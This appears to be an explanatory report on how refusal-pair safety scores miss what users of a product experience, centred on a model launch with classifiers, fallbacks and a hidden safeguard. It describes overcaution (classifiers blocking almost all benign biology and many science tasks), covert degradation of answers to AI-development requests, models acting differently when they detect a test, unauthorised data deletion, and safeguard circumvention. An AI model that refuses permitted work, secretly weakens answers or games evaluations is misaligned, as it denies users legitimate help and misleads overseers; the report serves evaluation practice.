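The wrapper that defeated the explanation measures worked by detecting when it was being tested. A chatbot that also detects tests can do better on both halves of a pair by refusing harmful requests more reliably and benign ones less often than it does with ordinary users. New or private questions don't prevent this, because they can still look like a test.

Models now often mention that they might be under evaluation. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI in scenarios designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Partly because of this awareness, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how well aligned Astra is.

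A model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. OpenAI checked for this in a simulation based on about 54,000 real coding tasks from its own staff. In this more natural setting, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test only 9.6% of the time. A monitor flagged 53% fewer serious unauthorised actions, such as deleting data without asking, for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was 57%. Stated awareness of a test therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but the check can't detect awareness that a model leaves out of its reasoning.

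Evaluators could make the same comparison for a refusal pair by calculating the rates of harmful compliance and over-refusal separately for replies whose reasoning mentions a test and replies whose reasoning doesn't. If both rates were lower in the first group on prompts of similar difficulty, the published pair would probably make the model look better than it is.

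## Do published pairs of scores describe the systems people use?

Published scores may not match what users get, even if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. People use a product, in which the developer has usually combined the model with a system prompt and classifiers (separate AI systems that check requests and can stop the model from answering). A developer can measure harmful compliance and over-refusal for the model alone, for the model with a system prompt, or for the whole product. The results can differ a lot, as they did for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026.

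### Two measures of caution at Fable 5's launch

Anthropic released one underlying model as Mythos 5, for a few vetted organisations and with some safeguards lifted, and as Fable 5, for everyone. Fable 5 had new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Claude's outputs. When a classifier flagged a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the app told the user.

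Anthropic said in its launch post that this fallback happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic (2026) reported far lower rates of over-refusal in the system card, the test report that accompanies a release.

| Model | Harmless replies to harmful requests, API | Benign requests refused, API | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
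|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5, no added safeguards | 97.09% | 0.03% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.49% |

The 0.01% and the 5% can both be right because they measure different things. The 0.01% is a share of benign test prompts on sensitive subjects, from 16 policy areas and in seven languages. The 5% is an upper limit on the share of real sessions, on any subject, in which the classifier steps in, including those in which it is right to do so.

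A session also contains many requests. If every session had 20 requests and the classifiers fired at random, a fallback in 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests triggered one. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi says the safeguards fire on something like 5% of a user's queries, which could be a large overestimate for a typical user.

An average block rate over all sessions would greatly underestimate how often a biologist's queries are blocked, because most sessions have nothing to do with biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

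### Why a fallback may not count as a refusal

Anthropic ran Fable's tests of harmful and benign requests with the classifiers and the switch to Opus 4.8 active, so disabled safeguards don't explain the low over-refusal rate. The rate may be low because the test prompts rarely touched the subjects that the classifiers cover, or because the classifiers did fire and the grader counted Opus 4.8's reply as an answer. Anthropic defines over-refusal as the share of benign prompts that the model "declined to engage with", and a reply from Opus 4.8 does engage with the prompt.

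The second explanation would make the score almost blind to the classifiers. Suppose Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 refuse benign requests at the rates in the table, whether or not a classifier has flagged them. The over-refusal rate then depends on how the grader treats a fallback:

| Benign requests flagged | Over-refusal if a fallback counts as an answer | Over-refusal if a fallback counts as a refusal |
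|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 5.03% |
| 50% | 0.19% | 50.0% |
| All | 0.35% | 100% |

In the middle column, a developer could flag every benign request and still report an over-refusal rate of 0.35%. The over-refusal score therefore no longer counterbalances the harm score, because the easiest way to reduce harm is to flag more requests, which barely changes over-refusal. Flagging benign requests lowers the quality of the answers instead, so the second measure would have to be the whole system's performance on benign tasks in the flagged subjects.

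A fallback needs its own category because it is better than a refusal and worse than the requested answer. The case for counting it as an answer is reasonable. Anthropic calls it "a far better experience than an outright refusal", and thezvi argues that users should compare Fable with using Opus for everything, since Anthropic was never going to offer them Mythos. But someone who chose Fable for a hard chemistry problem and got a fallback did not get what they asked for, and Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users experience its extra caution "as a model refusing to respond".

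By default, the API blocked flagged requests and returned a reason, and customers had to set up the switch to Opus 4.8 themselves. If Anthropic tested the API with switching active, as its description suggests, the 0.01% in the API column applies to a configuration that customers had to opt into.

Other scores in the same card leave out the classifiers. On a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests and succeeded on 99.64% of dual-use and benign security tasks, such as running network reconnaissance tools. Anthropic labels these results clearly and explains that testing Fable would mix the model's decisions with the classifiers'. But the 99.64% is a poor measure of what Fable's users get, because Fable's classifiers send many such requests to Opus 4.8.

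### How outside evaluators scored the fallbacks

Outside evaluators had to choose how to treat tasks that Fable didn't answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, compares their choices.

| Evaluator and test | Score including Opus 4.8's answers | Score by another method |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Intelligence Index | 64.9, first place | None |
| Vals AI, overall index | 75.14% | 74.92%, with refusals as failures |
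| Vals AI, GPQA Diamond | 93.18%, second place | 55.56%, 94th place, with refusals as failures |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | 22.8%, on tasks that Fable did alone |

Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions, and included Opus 4.8's answers in the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable refused 9% of the questions and scored 53%, a record at the time. If the evaluators had counted the refusals as failures, the score would have been between 44% and 53%, depending on how many of those questions Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

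Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, published its results both ways. The choice hardly affected its overall index but made a 37.6-point difference to Fable's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, because Opus 4.8 answered at least that share correctly in its place. Since these are exam questions, few of those refusals can have prevented any harm. Vals AI also found that Fable refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

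Agents' Last Exam tests long tasks that an agent carries out with tools. It reports that Fable refused about 35% of them, often because a classifier labelled a science task "cybersecurity or biology" and switched models partway through. The pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and 22.8% on the others, though the diverted tasks may have been harder.

These figures are not quite consistent. If 35% of the tasks had been diverted, the combined pass rate would have been 21.0%, but the evaluators reported 22.0%, which implies that about 15% were diverted. The 35% may include tasks that the combined score treats differently. If every diverted task counted as a failure, the pass rate would be about 15% with 35% of tasks diverted, or about 19% with 15% diverted. GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%, so Fable trails it by 2 to 9 points, depending on how diverted tasks are counted.

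Each of the three approaches is reasonable for some purpose. Someone using Anthropic's apps gets Opus 4.8's reply when Fable is unavailable, so the blended score is the relevant one. A company whose software calls the API without a fallback gets no reply, so it should count refusals as failures. A researcher tracking the abilities of the newest model wants a score for only the tasks that model did itself. But comparing scores from different approaches is misleading, and it is easy to do by accident. Claude Code recorded a switch between models in a separate log event, not in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus 4.8's work.

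Refusal rates of 8%, 9% and 35% are far higher than the 0.01% in the system card, but they come from tests with far more science than most people's conversations, so they overstate how often a typical user met a fallback. They still show that the system card's benign prompts missed the subjects where Fable was most cautious, or that Anthropic's grader accepted the fallbacks.

Fable's terms also made one independent check harder. Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable because doing so would have given Anthropic its private questions.

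### A safeguard that neither score would register

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, against people using it to develop rival frontier models. The safeguard covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. When it detected such a request, Fable still answered, but the safeguard made the answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic's original system card, as thezvi quotes it, lists three methods: rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity with steering vectors, and using a lightly retrained version of the model.

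Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It described the policy in the system card, but users had no way of knowing when it applied to them. According to Fortune (2026), critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't.

A refusal pair would not detect this safeguard, because a deliberately weakened answer is neither harmful nor a refusal and so leaves both the harm rate and the over-refusal rate unchanged. Such an answer resembles the vague, agreeable reply described earlier in the discussion of gaming, but is harder to spot because it may look like a competent attempt. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about three affected ones. To find the effect, evaluators would have to send requests about AI development to the same model with the safeguard on and off,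 and compare the quality of the work.

Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the policy and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests on biology and cybersecurity do, and API users would get a reason for the refusal.

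Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because doing so would produce fewer false positives. If users can see when a safeguard fires, attackers can reword a request until it gets through. The developer then has to widen the safeguard to catch the rewordings, which also blocks more innocent requests. A hidden safeguard can be narrower because attackers can't tell when it has fired. Anthropic warned that the visible version would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

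The argument is sound for the requests that the safeguard affects, but Thezvi points out that a hidden safeguard also affects everyone who suspects it. If a hidden safeguard changes 0.03% of answers but leaves the users who receive another 3% wondering whether theirs were changed, it could do more damage than a visible safeguard that fires ten times as often. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who had criticised the policy in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

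The episode also shows that judging developers only on refusal rates gives them an incentive to weaken answers quietly rather than block requests visibly, because a hidden reduction in quality doesn't raise the refusal count. Nothing suggests that this was Anthropic's motive. The company said it was concerned about false positives among real users, and it had published its own estimate of the safeguard's reach.

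The fallbacks also show a gap in disclosure that isn't evidence of an intention to mislead. Anthropic announced them prominently, admitted that they would catch harmless requests, notified users of its apps each time and described which safeguards were active in its tests. The over-refusal rate gave an incomplete picture because the rest of the information was in other documents and used other denominators. Anthropic did deliberately conceal each use of the AI-development safeguard, but it disclosed that it was doing so.

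### One name, several systems

A system card reports results from one point in time, as Anthropic said of its results for Fable 5. The classifiers changed several times over the next two months, but the model's name stayed the same.

| Date in 2026 | Change to Fable 5's safeguards | Effect on benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Fallback on almost all biology queries |
| 11 June | Anthropic announces visible fallbacks for AI-development requests | More false positives expected |
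| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |

Before the July change, researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards, and on 12 June the US government put export controls on the model, which led Anthropic to suspend it for everyone. The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often. This trade-off between harm and over-refusal took place in the classifier, so the model's own scores wouldn't reflect it.

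The changelog in the official version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records the new policy on AI-development requests. Recording such a change is good practice, but the entries for 11 and 25 June don't mention any new measurement of over-refusal.

For the biology update, Anthropic published a figure for only one of the two paired metrics. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, but it said only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A classifier that had become more lenient could produce the same drop. Anthropic says it rewrote the classifier's rules in detail and retrained it, so it is plausible that the classifier now distinguishes better between harmful and harmless requests, but the published figure isn't enough to confirm this.

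### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic separated the layers more clearly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the tests of harmful and benign requests leave out the extra safeguards used in production. The conclusion depends on whether the model has claude.ai's system prompt:

| Model | Harmless replies, API | Benign requests refused, API | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Benign requests refused, claude.ai |
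|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Fable 5.1's scores on the API and on claude.ai differed enough that a reader who saw only one pair would reach the wrong conclusion about the other. On the API, tested without a system prompt, the model gave harmful replies more often, and there was already almost no over-refusal to reduce. Most of its API shortfall against another recent model, Opus 5, came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. On claude.ai, the pair showed a joint improvement, because harmful replies stayed level while over-refusal fell by two-fifths.

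Fable 5's API figures are identical in the June and September cards. If Anthropic carried them over, the September table compares a system with its classifiers on to a model with classifiers off. This probably matters little, because Mythos 5 scored nearly the same without classifiers. Fable 5's claude.ai figures changed between the cards, from 98.51% and 0.49% to 99.54% and 0.59%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its tests.

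The September card also reports two error rates for the cybersecurity classifier. One chart shows that it caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test. A classifier that flagged everything would do that too, so a second chart shows how often it blocked real sessions that another model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Some of the reduction comes from a policy change, because Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which was previously forbidden. That change helps defenders, but it doesn't make the classifier better at distinguishing harmful requests from defensive ones.

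For Fable 5.2, the current version, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, states that benchmark scores are with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. It gives Mythos 5.2's scores, labeled as such, for the cybersecurity and protein-design tests. On one test of scientific work it gives both models' scores, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards lower the score by at most about a point there. The page says that "many queries" in the protected subjects go to weaker models but doesn't say what share, and the detailed safety results are in the system card.

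### Which half OpenAI publishes

OpenAI has emphasised different scores in the pair at different times. Its Safety Evaluations Hub, a public page of test results, listed both the "not_unsafe" measure described earlier and "not_overrefuse", the share of benign requests that the model answers. OpenAI used not_unsafe for disallowed content in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, and used it again in the GPT-5.6 card.

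For GPT-5, the helpfulness score paired with not_unsafe appeared in OpenAI's separate paper on safe-completions, so readers had to combine two public documents that used different prompts and graders. For GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI put both halves of the pair on one chart, the Safety Pareto chart discussed earlier.

The measure may have changed for a technical reason: a model trained to give partial, safe help clearly refuses less often, so counting refusals reveals less about how useful it is. A thin or evasive answer can still lower the helpfulness score on Astra's chart.

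OpenAI runs these tests without its product safeguards, so the scores measure only the effect of training and stay valid if the company later adjusts a filter. But the chart doesn't show how often those filters block benign requests. A GPT-5.6 Sol user who has to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model is in much the same position as a Fable user whose prompt the classifiers have sent to Opus 4.8. Neither company's main pair of scores counts these cases as refusals.

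### What a complete report would contain

A developer could close most of these gaps with data it already has. A complete report on a refusal pair would give:

- **Both error rates for each layer.** These are the model alone, the model with its usual system prompt, and the finished product in its default settings, all on the same prompts.
- **Four outcomes for each request.** The requested model answered, another model answered, the model refused, or a filter blocked the request and nobody answered.
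- **Results by subject.** An overall rate of 1% could mean a small nuisance for everyone or a near-total block for chemists.
- **A rate per request as well as per session,** with an estimate of how many of the flagged requests were harmless.
- **The quality of fallback answers,** measured by giving the same benign tasks to both models.
- **Any safeguard that weakens answers without notice,** with its estimated reach and a comparison of results with it on and off.
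- **The date and version of each safeguard,** with new figures for both halves whenever the developer changes one.

Some of this information could help attackers. For example, a detailed list of which benign biology requests get through would also show where the classifier's boundary lies. Developers can avoid that by publishing rates for broad subjects and letting outside evaluators check the individual prompts in private.
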